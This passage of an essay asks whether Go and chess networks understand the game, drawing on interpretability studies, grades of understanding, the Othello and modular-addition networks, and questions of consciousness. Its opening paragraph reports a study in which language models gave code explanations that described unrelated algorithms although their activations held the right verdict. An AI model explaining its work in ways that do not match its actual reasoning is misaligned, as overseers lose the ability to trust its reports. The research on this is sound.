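In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show that a program can carry the right information while writing an explanation and still write the wrong one, which is a reason to be careful about inferring understanding from such concepts. They trained small language models so that a linear classifier could read a separate checking program's verdict from the activations for an explanation. In their Go experiment, the classifier used the activations for a comment to predict which of ten ranges KataGo's estimated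 winning chance fell into, with 81 per cent accuracy. In an experiment with computer code, the classifier was right 98.6 per cent of the time, but the explanations described unrelated algorithms. They showed this failure only for code, not for Go.

Chess commentary can also read well without fitting the position, so *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) breaks comments into single claims and checks the factual ones with chess software. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, test something closer to Hills's requirement about similar cases. They ask language models to name features that distinguish the positions after a good chess move from those after a weaker one. A feature scores well only if it is present in new positions that keep the advantage and absent from new positions that don't, including some very similar ones.

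Most of the models' suggestions failed. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, suggested the feature that White had bishops on c1 and g2. This fitted the examples but was also true of every similar position in which White had lost the advantage, so it scored zero. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent when asked directly. Press and Golubev then had the models build a collection of features, keeping those that occurred more often in winning positions than in losing ones across 200,000 positions. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6 per cent when it chose explanations from its collection.

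Fifteen titled chess players preferred the new explanations in about 60 per cent of 232 comparisons, though the margin of error includes an even split. Press and Golubev report that the method also finds useful concepts in Go. They say a high score shows that a concept distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not that the engine used it.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) connects a language model to the internal activations of a chess network, so the text can draw on what that network represents. An experimenter could use such a connection in Go to test whether the reason given for a move is the real one. If they changed the network's activations from "this ladder works" to "this ladder fails", the move and the explanation should both change. If only the move changed, the explanation would not reflect the real reason for the move.

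Unlike AlphaGo Zero, general language models can talk about many subjects but read Go positions badly. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave several of them life-and-death problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right first move in 80 per cent of the easiest problems when it could choose from four options. On the hardest of the three levels tested, without options, it found 19 per cent. Most of the models also explored the possible moves more like an unguided search than like KataGo. Newer models may do better, but a model could correctly explain what two eyes are and still not see how to make them, so being able to explain a concept isn't enough for understanding either.

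### Understanding in degrees

Several philosophers think that understanding comes in degrees, whereas the critics mostly treat it as a yes-or-no question. Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that don't require their possessor to understand them. A calculator adds without knowing what numbers are. He thought comprehension was built up from competences, with no sharp line where it begins, rather than being a separate ingredient.

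Dennett also distinguished kinds of creatures by how they find out what to do. Some have only inborn responses, some try things and repeat what is rewarded, and some can try things out in their heads first. People, and perhaps few others, also use thinking tools they got from others, such as words and diagrams. AlphaGo Zero's training resembles learning from reward, and its search resembles trying things out in the head, but it has no equivalent of the names and explanations a Go student gets from a teacher. It therefore falls somewhere in the middle of Dennett's classification, though we can't infer from this how well it understands ladders in particular.

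In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Cameron Buckner compares neural networks with the mental faculties that empiricist philosophers described. He defends a moderate empiricism, which says that abstract knowledge comes from experience but requires general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. A network can model one of these faculties without being a complete mind. On this reading, AlphaGo Zero's layers work somewhat like perception when they turn the arrangement of stones into more abstract features, and its search is a limited counterpart of imagination.

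This kind of empiricist can accept the general-purpose parts that Marcus says the designers built in. But the comparison with faculties is about how a program learns, and the program may still learn the wrong thing, as KataGo did with large rings.

In *Mechanistic Indicators*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding by what happens inside the network. They wrote about language models, but we can apply their grades to a Go network.

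| Kind of understanding | What the network has | A possible example with ladders |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One representation for the many forms that a thing can take | The same activity marks a working ladder in any corner |
| State-of-the-world | Representations connected into a picture of the current facts | The network connects the stone on Q16 with the failure of this ladder, and adjusts when the stone is gone |
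| Principled | A compact procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of cases | The network follows the chase in any ladder instead of recognising common ones |

Their example of the second kind is the Othello network in which researchers had used probes to read a representation of the board. The network learned only from lists of moves. The researchers withheld every game that began with a certain opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games. When they changed its representation of a disc from black to white, it chose moves that were legal only on the changed board. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this representation, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough.

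A Go network receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to work out where the stones are. State-of-the-world understanding in Go would have to involve facts that the input doesn't state directly, such as which groups are dead.

For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz use a small network that learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to treat each number a as an angle, 2πa/113, and to add angles with formulas such as

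cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network gets the remainder without a separate step. To choose an answer c, it in effect calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for several whole numbers k and adds the results. For the right answer, 13, every term is 1. For 14, the term with k = 1 is 0.998, almost as high, but a term with k = 40 would be −0.61. Adding several terms therefore gives the right answer the highest total. The network had replaced a long list of sums with a procedure that works for all of them.

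If a Go network settled ladders with a procedure like this, it would be much harder to say that it had only memorised them. The Sokoban network that extends routes square by square does something similar. But ELF OpenGo kept making ladder mistakes, and the repairs to KataGo's handling of rings were piecemeal, which suggests that neither network had found a fully general procedure for the problem it struggled with. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a network can use rules of thumb and general procedures side by side. A Go program could therefore have a principled understanding of one part of the game and only rules of thumb for another, so the question of whether it understands Go as a whole may not have a useful answer.

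They argue that the addition network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, citing Hills among others. The network draws the right conclusions in new cases, as Hills requires, but it can't follow or give an explanation, so it meets only part of her account. Searle wouldn't count this as understanding either, because he thinks manipulating symbols isn't enough, however efficiently it is done. The grades are most useful to someone who already agrees that understanding consists in grasping connections and wants to know how far a particular network has got.

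### Consciousness and moral status

None of this evidence bears directly on whether a Go program is conscious or whether it matters morally how we treat it. Probes, interventions and altered boards can show what information a program has and how it uses it, but not whether it experiences anything, and theories of consciousness disagree about what would show that. A program might pass every test in this section without feeling anything, and a newborn baby, who can presumably feel pain, would fail them all. A value output close to −1 isn't evidence of distress, because the network learned to produce it as an estimate that the player will lose. People who base moral status on the capacity to suffer would need separate evidence of that capacity, and those who base it on something else would need to explain why playing Go well, or even understanding it, should count.
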